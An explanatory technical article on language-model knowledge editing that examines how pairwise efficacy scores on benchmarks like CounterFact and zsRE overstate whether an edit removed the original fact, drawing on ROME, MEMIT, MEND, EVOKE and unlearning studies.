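# Evaluation metrics that overstate how completely a model edit overwrote a fact

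## What an edit is and how its success is scored

Model editing, also called knowledge editing, means changing a trained language model's answer to one factual question without retraining the whole model. Language models learn facts from their training text, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) notes that a model from 2019 might still rate Theresa May as more likely than Boris Johnson to be prime minister of the UK. Retraining to fix such errors is expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the cost of training LLaMA, an open model from Meta, at over $2.4 million. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) reports that editing one fact in the much smaller GPT-2 XL took about two seconds.

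Published success rates for such edits are often close to 100%, but the same edited models can still return the original answer, or fail to give the new one, when tested differently.

### From probabilities to an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often a single token, while a rare name may take several. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

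Given the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", a model might assign "Ankara" a probability of 0.70, "Istanbul" 0.15 and "Glasgow" 0.0001, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens (these numbers are invented). To turn these probabilities into text, a program picks one token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "Ankara". Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it gives "Istanbul" about 15% of the time. Free generation means repeating this process until the model's own output ends the answer.

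An answer can therefore be absent from the output and still have substantial probability. Suppose an edit raises the probability of "Glasgow" to 0.55 and leaves "Ankara" at 0.40. Greedy decoding always prints "Glasgow", but sampling still prints "Ankara" 40% of the time.

Longer answers bring a second complication. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place:

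P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

In free generation, one early wrong token changes the input for every token after it. Many editing papers avoid this by feeding in the correct earlier tokens during the test, which is called teacher forcing.

### What an edit replaces

Meng and colleagues write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The example above is (Gazi University, headquarters, Ankara). An edit replaces the object with a new one, such as Glasgow.

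This is a narrower change than "changing a fact" might suggest. Each edit works in only one direction, so "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" need separate edits. The survey *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes knowledge modification, which turns a piece of knowledge k into k′, from knowledge erasure, which turns k into nothing. Its general definition of a successful edit is one that changes the model's output on k and leaves its output on everything else the same. Because this definition covers only outputs, a model could meet it on every prompt anyone tries and still hold the original answer somewhere in its weights.

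### Seven methods that recur

Most editing methods work on a model's feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately. Many researchers treat these layers as a kind of lookup table, in which a vector representing the subject (the key) retrieves a vector representing its properties (the value). Five of the seven methods change the existing weights, while the other two add a separate memory beside them, and this difference is the important one for what follows.

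Fine-tuning, the simplest editing method, continues training the model on the one fact until the new answer becomes probable. Constrained fine-tuning limits the damage, for instance by keeping every weight close to its old value. FT-M, the most common variant in later comparisons, trains a single feed-forward layer and masks part of the text in the training loss. According to *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024), this brings it closer to ordinary fine-tuning than the older constrained version, FT-L.

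MEND, from Mitchell and colleagues, trains small auxiliary networks in advance to convert the weight change that fine-tuning on one example would make into a more targeted one.

ROME, from Meng and colleagues, edits one feed-forward matrix W in the middle of the model. It computes a key k for the subject, searches for a value v that makes the model predict the new answer, and then changes W as little as possible, in a least-squares sense, so that Wk = v.

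MEMIT extends ROME to edit thousands of facts at once. It spreads the change over a range of layers, six of them in GPT-J (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*).

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a projection step to this kind of update. The projection removes the part of the weight change that would affect a large sample of other facts, so the matrix still returns the same values for those facts.

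GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE (Hartvigsen and colleagues) attaches a codebook to one layer. Each entry holds the model's internal state on an edited prompt, a radius around that state, and a replacement output. If a new input's state falls within the radius, the layer returns the replacement output; otherwise it runs as usual. WISE (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies one feed-forward matrix and edits the copy. For each query, a router measures how much the outputs of the copy and the original differ, and uses the copy only if the difference exceeds a threshold.

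All seven train towards the new answer, and none of their objectives contains a term for the original answer. The original answer's probability on the edited prompt falls only because probabilities must sum to one. ROME even includes a term that keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to what they were, so that the subject does not turn into a different kind of thing. This is sensible, but it encourages the model to preserve what it already associated with the subject.

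### Benchmarks and measures

Researchers usually score edits on three measures. Efficacy is the share of edits that succeed on the prompt used to make them. Generalization is the share that succeed on rewordings of that prompt. Specificity is the share of other facts that stay as they were. Some papers call these reliability, generality and locality. In the example from Meng and colleagues' MEMIT paper, an edit changes the model's answer for Michael Jordan's sport to baseball. The question "What sport does he play professionally?" tests generalization, and a question about Kobe Bryant, whose sport should still be basketball, tests specificity.

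Two datasets supply most of the prompts. The first, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), began as a question-answering dataset. Meng and colleagues built the second, CounterFact, specifically to test editing. It has 21,919 records. They print a sample from each:

| | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Panzer 58 | Gazi University |
| Edit prompt | What year was Panzer 58 commissioned? | The headquarters of Gazi University is in |
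| New answer | 1958 | Glasgow |
| Original answer | no entry | Ankara |
| Rewording | What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58? | Gazi University is headquartered in |
| Specificity prompt | When did the wave hill walk off end | The headquarter of Turkish Red Crescent is located in |

In the zsRE version that Meng and colleagues used, the new answer is true, so the edit is a correction. Mitchell and colleagues had used a different version, in which the new answers were plausible alternatives drawn from another model's predictions. In CounterFact the new answer is false, because earlier benchmarks often used new answers that were already likely under the model, which made editing look easier than it was. On zsRE, for example, GPT-2 XL scored 22.2% on efficacy before any edit.

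A zsRE record does not include the model's answer from before the edit, so a researcher who wants to know whether that answer survived has to record it separately. CounterFact lists an original answer, but it is the true one according to Wikidata, and a given model may never have produced it.

The specificity prompts also differ. zsRE pairs each edit with a random unrelated question, while CounterFact uses neighbours, meaning other subjects that share the original answer. For example, an edit that moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow should change only that link, so it has spilled over if the model also moves the Turkish Red Crescent from Ankara to Glasgow. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL without a constraint, specificity fell only from 24.2% to 23.2% on zsRE, but from 78.1% to 40.4% on CounterFact. The edits in the two datasets differ, so this is not a clean comparison,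 but they concluded that the zsRE score was a poor detector of damage.

Efficacy also names two different measures. Fang and colleagues explain that a zsRE edit counts as successful if the new answer is the model's top prediction, while a CounterFact edit only needs the new answer to be more probable than the original one, which is the pairwise criterion. They report that after 2,000 successive ROME edits to Llama 3, efficacy was 64.4% on CounterFact and 2.0% on zsRE. By then the model was presumably too damaged to answer many questions, but it could still rank one of two given answers above the other, and ranking them at random would succeed half the time.

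Both datasets remain in use. For example, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses CounterFact and applies editing to models that fill in masked text instead of generating it from left to right.

### Three claims that a score might support

A reader who sees an efficacy of 99% could take it to mean any of the following:

- The edited model can produce the new answer. There is at least one prompt, usually the one used for the edit, on which it comes out.
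- The edited model normally produces the new answer. It comes out in the wordings and settings in which people would actually ask, with nobody supplying part of it.
- The original answer is gone. No ordinary way of asking brings it back.

When efficacy requires the new answer to be the model's top prediction, success is decent evidence that the model can produce that answer. Success under the pairwise criterion is weaker evidence, since a third answer may be more probable than both the old and new ones. Neither criterion measures how often the model normally produces the new answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the 96.8% success in earlier reports with 38.5% when edited models answer questions freely.

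Whether the original answer is gone is a separate question from whether the model gives the new one. A model can also lose the original answer without giving the new one, as happens when edits reduce its output to gibberish.

Efficacy can show that the original answer has almost disappeared only if it is reported as the new answer's probability, and only for the prompt tested. If that probability is 0.98, the original answer can have at most 0.02. A count of successes does not include the probability, and the probabilities can differ on another prompt.

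Meng and colleagues edited a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, once with ROME and once by fine-tuning the attention weights, which carry information between token positions. Both edited models wrote that the tower is in Rome when given the edited sentence, so a test on that sentence alone would have scored the two edits the same. But when asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?", the ROME model called it the symbol of Rome, while the attention-edited model called it a symbol of France and went on to write about the French Revolution in Paris.

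GRACE and WISE keep all the original weights, so no experiment is needed to establish that the original answer is still stored. Any query that falls outside the radius or below the router's threshold goes through those weights. Wang and colleagues measured GRACE after single edits to Llama 2 on zsRE. Efficacy was 0.99 and generalization was 0.36, the same value they report for the unedited model on that dataset. That is the expected result if most rewordings miss the codebook and reach the old weights, but the scores alone do not show which answers the model gave.

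The design of a method that changes weights does not establish whether its edits completely overwrite the original fact. ROME overwrites part of one of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, and Meng and colleagues hypothesize that the middle layers accumulate information about a subject together. The other layers may well still contribute to the original answer, and only tests aimed at that answer can establish how much and on which prompts.

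Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the edit. Somebody updating the name of a prime minister may be content if the model reliably gives the new name, and the model still needs the old one to answer questions about the past. Hartvigsen and colleagues present GRACE's untouched weights as an advantage because they protect everything else the model does. But an edit meant to remove something, such as private data, fails if it only makes the new answer come out first. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* lists removing private data among the reasons for knowledge erasure.

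## Counting an edit as successful when the new answer outranks the old

The pairwise criterion became common in model editing through CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues published in 2022 with a set of scores. Several of these scores compare the edited model's probability of the new answer, P(new), with its probability of the original answer in the record, P(original).

On the prompt used for the edit, there are two scores:

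- The Efficacy Score is the share of edits for which P(new) > P(original).
- The Efficacy Magnitude is the mean of P(new) − P(original) over all edits.

The Paraphrase Score and Paraphrase Magnitude measure the same two quantities on the two rewordings of the prompt in each record. Meng and colleagues tested specificity with the reverse comparison, in which the edited model passes on a prompt about a neighbouring subject if P(original) is still greater than P(new).

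"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduced scores that compare the likelihood of the new answer with that of the old one, because the usual tests on zsRE could not distinguish superficial changes in wording from deeper changes to a fact. To avoid new answers that were already likely, the paper draws each one from the true answers for other subjects of the same relation, so that a city replaces a city and a language replaces a language. These false answers mostly start out less likely than the true one, so if one becomes more likely after the edit, the edit has at least changed something.

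The Efficacy Score alone cannot show whether the model merely repeats the target word after one particular sentence. To detect that, Meng and colleagues relied on the other tests, which used rewordings, neighbouring subjects, and text that the model writes about the subject. In their later paper on MEMIT, they write that the memory has been edited "at a superficial level" when the new answer becomes more probable than the old one.

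### Passing without giving the new answer

The criterion compares two answers and leaves out every other answer the model might give. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL, before any edit, described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. Suppose that somebody now edits the model to say that Millikan worked in medicine, and that the record gives the true answer, physics, as the original. After the edit, the probabilities might look like this (the edit and the numbers are invented):

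| Answer | Probability after the edit |
|---|---|
| Astronomy | 40% |
| Medicine (new answer) | 6% |
| Physics (original answer in the record) | 5% |
| All other answers together | 49% |

The pairwise criterion counts this edit as a full success, so it adds as much to the Efficacy Score as an edit that raises the probability of "medicine" to 99%. But greedy decoding still outputs "astronomy", the model's answer before the edit, and sampling produces "medicine" only about one time in seventeen, so a user would probably notice no difference.

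The example depends on CounterFact treating the true answer as the original one, regardless of what the model answered before the edit. The formal definitions can hide this. For instance, Fang and colleagues call the second answer in the comparison the model's original output.

Severe damage to a model can also raise its score. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues tested several editing methods by making 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. After the ROME edits, the model passed 50.2% of the efficacy tests, 50.4% of the rewordings and 50.2% of the neighbour tests, which is about what chance would produce. The paper's overall score, the harmonic mean of the three, rose from 22.4 for the unedited model to 50.3, while a separate measure, the similarity of the model's writing to reference texts, fell from 29.4 to 3.3.

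Fine-tuning with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, reached an efficacy of 99.4% in the same experiment, slightly above MEMIT's 98.9%. Yet Meng and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model suffered "complete generation failure". They caught the problem because they also used other measures, including a score for variety in the generated text, which had dropped from 622.4 to 293.9, a sign of heavy repetition.

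### The 2022 results

Meng and colleagues ran their main comparison on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 7,500 CounterFact records. Their ranking of methods is out of date, but the results still help explain the criterion because the paper reports magnitudes alongside the scores. The comparison includes two methods not yet described. Knowledge Neurons changes the weights of a few selected neurons, and Knowledge Editor, like MEND, uses a trained auxiliary network to predict the weight change.

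| Method | Efficacy Score (%) | Efficacy Magnitude (points) | Paraphrase Score (%) | Paraphrase Magnitude (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | −4.8 | 24.7 | −5.0 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | −3.4 | 28.0 | −3.3 |
| Knowledge Editor | 84.3 | 33.9 | 75.4 | 14.6 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 70.9 | 65.4 | 12.2 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 91.5 | 48.7 | 28.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 98.8 | 87.9 | 46.6 |
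| ROME | 100.0 | 97.9 | 96.4 | 62.7 |

The first row shows how little an edit has to change to count as successful. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL already gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of the records. (Its identical score on zsRE is a coincidence, because efficacy is measured differently there.) Across all records, the true answer was on average only 4.8 percentage points more probable than the false one, and an edit had only to close that gap.

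Such a small preference also suggests that in many records the model gave the original answer little probability even before the edit. The model may not have learned some of the facts, and some prompts allow many other continuations. For example, the sample record in the MEMIT paper changes the American football player Percy Snow from a linebacker to a goaltender, using the edit prompt "Percy Snow, the". Most of the words that could follow this prompt are not positions in a sport.

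The Efficacy Score is near its maximum for four of the six editing methods and barely distinguishes them. MEND and constrained fine-tuning both scored 99.1%, although the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 70.9 percentage points with MEND and 91.5 with constrained fine-tuning.

On rewordings, the success score and the size of the new answer's lead can rank methods in opposite orders. Knowledge Editor passed 75.4% of the rewordings with a mean lead of 14.6 points, while constrained fine-tuning passed only 48.7% with a mean lead of 28.9 points. Constrained fine-tuning seems to have put the new answer far ahead on about half of the rewordings, while Knowledge Editor put it modestly ahead on many more. The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. Constrained fine-tuning passed more rewordings on GPT-2 Large (63.0%) than on the larger GPT-2 XL, but its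 mean lead on GPT-2 Large was only 5.1 points.

After MEND edits, the new answer outranked the old on about two rewordings out of three (a Paraphrase Score of 65.4%). The mean lead of 12.2 points suggests that many of these successes were narrow, so the score may overstate how often the edit works. The text that Meng and colleagues print from the edited models fits that reading. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the MEND model gave medicine as his area of expertise in reply to one prompt, but in reply to another it described a collaboration with the physicist Henri Becquerel that led to the discovery of the neutron.

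### What a lead implies about the original answer

The magnitude puts a limit on how much probability the original answer can have kept. Write g for the lead of the new answer on a given prompt:

P(new) − P(original) = g

The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1:

P(new) + P(original) ≤ 1

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 2 × P(original) ≤ 1 − g, and therefore

P(original) ≤ (1 − g) / 2

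The same inequality holds for averages, so a mean lead limits the mean probability of the original answer. On rewordings, ROME's mean lead of 0.627 limits that probability to 18.7%, and MEND's mean lead of 0.122 limits it to 43.9%. On the edit prompt, the limits are much lower, about 1% for ROME and 15% for MEND.

These are upper limits, and the true values may be far lower. The original answer reaches the limit only if it and the new answer share all the probability. For the unedited model, the formula gives a limit of 52.5% on rewordings, but the real figure was almost certainly much smaller. So the ROME result is decent evidence that the original answer had lost most of its probability on those prompts, or never had much. The MEND result is consistent with the original answer keeping much of its probability, but doesn't show that it did.

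The probability of the new answer equals g plus P(original), so it lies between g and (1 + g) / 2. On rewordings, the average probability of the new answer is therefore between 62.7% and 81.4% for ROME and between 12.2% and 56.1% for MEND.

Very different sets of edits can also have the same average. A mean lead of 0.6 over ten edits could come from ten leads of 0.6, or from six leads of 1 and four ties, in each of which the original answer could have as much as 50%. Researchers have to measure the original answer's share directly, for instance by sampling many outputs or comparing log-likelihoods.

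#### Long answers

The bound assumes that P is the probability of the whole answer. According to *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the usual implementation instead averages the cross-entropy, or negative log probability, of the answer's tokens, and counts the edit as successful if the new answer has the lower average. This is equivalent to comparing the geometric means of the token probabilities. For an answer with n tokens, the geometric mean is the nth root of the answer's probability.

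The two versions agree for one-token answers but can disagree badly for longer ones. One edit in Liu and colleagues' paper makes the British Broadcasting Corporation the employer of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose this name takes three tokens, and the edited model gives "British" a probability of 0.30 and each of the other two a probability close to 1. The probability of the whole answer is about 0.30, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.30, or about 0.67. If the original answer is a single token with a probability of 0.65, the new answer has the higher geometric mean and the edit counts as a success, even though greedy decoding produces the original answer and sampling returns it about two times in three.

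Averaging keeps a long answer from being at a disadvantage merely because its probability is a product of more factors. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, instead treat CounterFact scoring as a multiple-choice question with two options and compare the likelihood of each entire answer. The Sagan edit would fail under that comparison.

If the 2022 magnitudes use the averaged version, the limits of 18.7% and 43.9% are approximate, though they would be exact if every answer were one token long. Many CounterFact answers are single common words, such as "English" or "medicine", so the error is probably modest for that dataset, but it could be larger for datasets with longer names.

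### The same edits under exact match

The Millikan and Sagan examples show that an edit can pass the pairwise test even when the model doesn't produce the new answer. Liu and colleagues provide data on how often this happens, although their paper is mainly about negated prompts. They applied nine recent methods to Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), making 2,000 edits per dataset with each method, in batches of 100. In the main results, they counted an edit as successful only if every token of the model's output matched the new answer. In an appendix, they scored the same setting with the pairwise criterion.

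The table gives both scores on the ordinary edit prompts for three of the nine methods. Each cell shows pairwise success first and exact match second, in percent. EMMET belongs to the same family as ROME and MEMIT. Multi-CounterFact is a version of CounterFact for editing many facts, and Wiki-CounterFact is another set of false facts. Liu and colleagues also used the individual edits from MQuAKE, a dataset built for questions that combine several facts.

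| Model and dataset | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | EMMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Multi-CounterFact | 99.6 / 98.2 | 99.4 / 95.6 | 99.2 / 97.0 |
| Llama 3, MQuAKE | 99.3 / 96.7 | 98.2 / 91.4 | 96.5 / 77.9 |
| Llama 3, Wiki-CounterFact | 94.6 / 77.5 | 92.4 / 65.4 | 92.4 / 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5, Multi-CounterFact | 98.0 / 93.4 | 96.4 / 86.0 | 97.0 / 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5, MQuAKE | 91.6 / 69.9 | 78.2 / 14.2 | 83.0 / 38.2 |
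| Qwen2.5, Wiki-CounterFact | 90.1 / 58.0 | 86.7 / 42.0 | 62.6 / 10.8 |

(Their fourth dataset, zsRE, is missing here because its records contain no original answer. The score that stands in for the pairwise one on zsRE measures how closely the output matches the new answer.)

On Multi-CounterFact with Llama 3, the choice of rule hardly matters, because when MEMIT ranks the new answer above the original, the new answer is nearly always the model's output as well. This counts in favour of the ranking criterion, since it was introduced with the CounterFact dataset.

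In other settings, the pairwise test and exact match often disagree. With MEMIT on Qwen2.5 and Wiki-CounterFact, at least 32 of every 100 edits passed the pairwise test but failed exact match. With EMMET the figure was at least 51, and with AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5 and MQuAKE it was at least 64. Longer answers may be part of the reason, because exact match requires every token to be right, while the pairwise test requires only a good average. Liu and colleagues do not break down their results by answer length, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

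It is also unclear what the model produced instead of the new answer. If both answers are single tokens and the new one is more probable than the original, the original cannot be the most probable output, so a failed match means that some third answer was. With longer answers, the model could still output the original, as in the Sagan example. Some mismatches may be harmless, such as a different form of the right name, and in those cases exact match makes the edits look worse than they are.

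The stricter exact-match rule also changes how methods compare. With Qwen2.5 on Wiki-CounterFact, AlphaEdit trails MEMIT by 3.4 points under the pairwise criterion and by 16 points under exact match. On the same data, AdaEdit narrowly beats RECT on pairwise success, 91.4% to 91.0%, but trails it on exact match, 54.8% to 61.6%.

### Reasons for keeping the criterion

Researchers keep using this criterion because it is practical. It takes little compute, since a program only has to calculate the probabilities of two given answers, without generating text or using a second model to judge it. It also avoids disputes about format. A strict string comparison may reject a correct answer if the model writes "Glasgow, Scotland" or "the city of Glasgow", while the pairwise test compares only probabilities.

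Open-ended prompts are another reason to compare the two answers. After "Percy Snow, the", a perfectly edited model could reasonably continue with "former", which would fail a test that requires "goaltender" as the next word. Comparing "goaltender" with "linebacker" is fairer on such a prompt because it removes the effect of other possible continuations.

The magnitude of the difference, in particular, can reveal changes too small to alter the output. For example, Knowledge Neurons moved the mean difference on GPT-2 XL from −4.8 to −3.4 points. A test of printed answers might have missed this effect, which is useful to a researcher trying to find out which weights matter for a fact.

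There is also some evidence that the comparison tracks human judgement when researchers apply it to rewordings. Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to compare texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning, over 50 facts. The volunteers were 1.8 times more likely to rate the ROME text as more consistent with the new fact. ROME also had a much higher Paraphrase Score than constrained fine-tuning (96.4% against 48.7%), although their Efficacy Scores were nearly equal (100.0% and 99.1%).

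Much of this defence depends on reporting more than the success count on the edit prompt, but papers soon stopped reporting the magnitudes. The MEMIT paper, published later in 2022, already gives only the counts for its probability tests. Fang and colleagues also define efficacy on CounterFact as a count, as does *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026). Without a magnitude, the bound has no value for g, and a pairwise success implies only that a one-token original answer has a probability below 50% on that prompt.

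## Measuring the probability left to the original answer

Residual probability is the probability an edited model still gives to the original answer. It can be almost as high as the probability of the new answer, even when the new answer is the model's top choice. A greedy test can't measure it because the test only shows the top choice. If the model gives "Glasgow" a 50% probability as the home of Gazi University, it outputs "Glasgow" whether "Ankara" has 45% or 0%.

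### From one output to many

Let r be the residual probability on some prompt. If a program draws k independent samples, the chance that the original answer appears at least once is

1 − (1 − r)^k

If the original answer keeps a probability of r = 0.45 after the edit, the chance that it appears at least once in ten independent samples is 1 − 0.55^10, or 99.7%. If r is 5%, the chance is 40%.

| Residual probability | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples |
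|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If an edited model still has a 0.1% probability of giving the original answer, a single user would probably never notice. But if the model answers the question 1,000 times, it has a 63% chance of giving the original answer at least once.

These figures assume that the program samples from the model's probabilities unchanged, but most software adjusts them first. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so a low temperature favours the most probable answer. If the new answer has a probability of 50% and the original 45%, a temperature of 0.2 lowers the original to about 37%. If the new answer has 90% and the original 5%, the same temperature lowers the original to roughly one in two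 million. Another setting, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their total probability exceeds p. At p = 0.8, the original answer in the second example can never appear, because the new answer's 90% already exceeds the limit. Finding no trace of the original answer in sampled output therefore means little unless the sampling settings are known.

A single run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token, so a one-token answer can be measured without sampling. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its token probabilities, but this covers only one wording. The model might also write "the Turkish capital" or "in Ankara". In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), models trained on identical knowledge scored differently on multiple-choice questions under the standard log-likelihood measure, but their scores converged when the test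 used the most favourable wording of each option. The probability of one string can therefore understate the probability left to the answer it expresses.

Sampling can catch any wording the scorer recognizes, but its results can disagree with the calculated probability. In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026), models trained to unlearn a reasoning skill gave fewer correct answers, yet the log-probability of the correct final answer rose. The log-probability of the worked solution fell, which suggests that the models went wrong before they reached the answer.

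### Log-likelihood margins

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn’t Learn*, compared the two answers' probabilities directly, using a log-likelihood margin:

margin = log P(new answer | question) − log P(original answer | question)

Both probabilities come from the edited model. The original answer is the one the model produced before the edit. CounterFact instead lists a true answer, which the model may never have produced. Because the margin is a difference of logarithms, it depends on the ratio of the probabilities, so it can separate a residual probability of 1% from one of 0.01%, which the Efficacy Magnitude barely distinguishes.

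Gu and colleagues used three methods to edit about 1,000 zsRE facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: AlphaEdit; RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to find its weight changes; and UltraEdit, which needs no training. The average margins were as follows.

| Method | Llama 3, edited question | Llama 3, rephrased | Qwen2.5, edited question | Qwen2.5, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
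| AlphaEdit | 14.40 | 10.94 | 3.41 | 4.32 |
| RLEdit | 8.17 | 6.65 | 3.39 | 2.95 |
| UltraEdit | 2.95 | 0.99 | −7.28 | −7.69 |

If the margins use natural logarithms, raising e to the margin gives the odds of the new answer against the original. UltraEdit's margin of 2.95 on Llama 3 means the new answer was about 19 times as probable as the original. If the two answers shared all the probability, the original would have about 5% and would appear at least once in ten samples 40% of the time. On rephrased questions, the margin of 0.99 means the new answer was about 2.7 times as probable. Under the same assumption, the original would have about 27% and would appear at least once in ten samples 96% of the time. AlphaEdit's margin of 14.40 corresponds to odds of about 1.8 million to one, so the original answer would almost never appear.

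As with the mean leads on CounterFact, very different edits can produce the same average. Margins of 10 and −4.1 also average 2.95, but after the second edit the original answer is still 60 times as probable as the new one.

#### Why answer length matters

Each extra token in an answer lowers its probability. Suppose that after an edit the probability of "Ankara" is 5%, and that ", Turkey" follows it a fifth of the time. The margin would be computed from 5% if the unedited model had answered "Ankara", but from 1% if it had answered "Ankara, Turkey". The second margin would be 1.6 higher, although the edited model is the same. That difference is larger than UltraEdit's average margin on rephrased questions.

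Length can also count against the new answer. In a sample record from Gu and colleagues, the question is who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, the model's original answer is "Aubert" and the new answer is "John Russell Hind". A model that had fully adopted the new answer might still put some probability on "J. R. Hind", which would lower the margin.

Some benchmarks correct for length. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), for example, reports length-normalized log-likelihoods for its mathematics questions. The margin isn't corrected for length, and averaging over tokens would bring back the problem in the Carl Sagan example, where the average was high even though the first token was improbable. Most of the new answers in these datasets have fewer than five tokens, according to Gu and colleagues, so I expect length to matter little for a margin of 14 but potentially a lot for a margin of 1.

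#### The missing starting point

Gu and colleagues don't report the margin for the unedited models. It was probably negative, since the original answer is the unedited model's own output, but without its size we can't tell how much the edits changed the odds. If the average margin on Llama 3 was −10 before editing, UltraEdit multiplied the odds in favour of the new answer by about 400,000, compared with about 50 if it was −1. Even UltraEdit's −7.28 on Qwen2.5, where the original answer remained about 1,450 times as probable as the new one, could be an improvement on a much lower margin before editing.

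The original answer may also lose probability partly because the edits disrupted many of the model's answers at once. Gu and colleagues measured how far the log-probability of the model's earlier answers to unrelated questions moved in either direction. After AlphaEdit, the average movement was 6.32 on Llama 3, which changes the probability by a factor of more than 500, and 14.48 on Qwen2.5. Gu and colleagues did not treat the margin as sufficient evidence of a changed memory, and added a multiple-choice test.

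### The original answer to a related question

An edit to one fact should change the answers to questions that depend on it. Suppose an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft instead of Bill Gates. The question "Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend?" should now lead to Reed College instead of Harvard. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, built a benchmark called EVOKE that includes 822 such questions, and scored them with five measures:

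- Original Answer Probability is the probability of the answer from before the edit, here Harvard.
- Correct Answer Probability is the probability of the answer that follows from the new fact, here Reed College.
- Direct Probability is the probability of the edit target itself, here "Steve Jobs", which makes no sense as an answer.
- The Answer Modify Score is the share of questions on which the correct answer is more probable than the original one.
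- The Editing Overfit Score is the share on which the correct answer is more probable than the edit target.

The results for GPT-J, in percent, show the first four. The last column gives pairwise success on the prompt used for the edit.

| Method | Original answer | Correct answer | Edit target | Correct beats original | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 12.61 | 5.20 | 0.27 | 30.66 | 13.29 |
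| MEND | 12.21 | 5.67 | 3.94 | 35.28 | 96.90 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 10.77 | 9.40 | 3.28 | 49.51 | 99.81 |
| Fine-tuning | 8.35 | 8.91 | 42.51 | 73.45 | 100.00 |
| MEMIT | 5.82 | 18.49 | 25.80 | 75.67 | 100.00 |
| ROME | 3.65 | 17.96 | 41.03 | 80.92 | 99.90 |

MEND passed the pairwise test on nearly 97% of edits, yet the original answers to the related questions kept almost all their probability. Constrained fine-tuning did little better. ROME cut the original answer's probability by 71% and MEMIT by 54%, but the original answer was still at least as probable as the correct one on about a fifth of the questions for ROME and a quarter for MEMIT.

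A fall in the original answer's probability doesn't show that the model is using the new fact. After ROME edits, the edit target had an average probability of 41%, more than twice that of the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues call this overfitting, because the model has learned to respond to mentions of Microsoft, for example, with the edit target "Steve Jobs", even when the question asks for a college.

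They also proposed a remedy, Learn the Inference, which trains the edited model to process the new fact much as an unedited model does when the fact is in its prompt. With ROME on GPT-J, it reduced the probability of the edit target from 41.03% to 11.12%. The probability of the original answer rose from 3.65% to 6.43%, while that of the correct answer hardly changed. Part of the original answer's earlier decline may have occurred because an inappropriate answer took probability from it.

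The original answer's average probability also fell sharply on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, from 21.79% to 9.06% with ROME and to 6.05% with MEMIT. EVOKE scores the edited fact itself only with the pairwise criterion, so these averages apply to the related questions and don't measure how much probability "Bill Gates" kept on the edit prompt.

Researchers still use the benchmark. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) chose it partly because its related questions resemble ones people might ask. The paper criticizes another dataset for filling its prompts with modifiers that steer the model towards a particular continuation. These modifiers make probabilities easy to score but may make the test unrealistic.

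### Sampling in research on unlearning

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model without necessarily replacing it. Unlearning researchers have studied the limits of evaluating a model from a single output more closely than editing researchers have, because a private detail leaks even if it appears in only one reply out of fifty.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The unlearning appeared to have worked under greedy decoding, but sampled answers still contained the relevant keywords. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10%. The bound allows for leaks that the samples could have missed, so the true rate on those questions may be below 10%.

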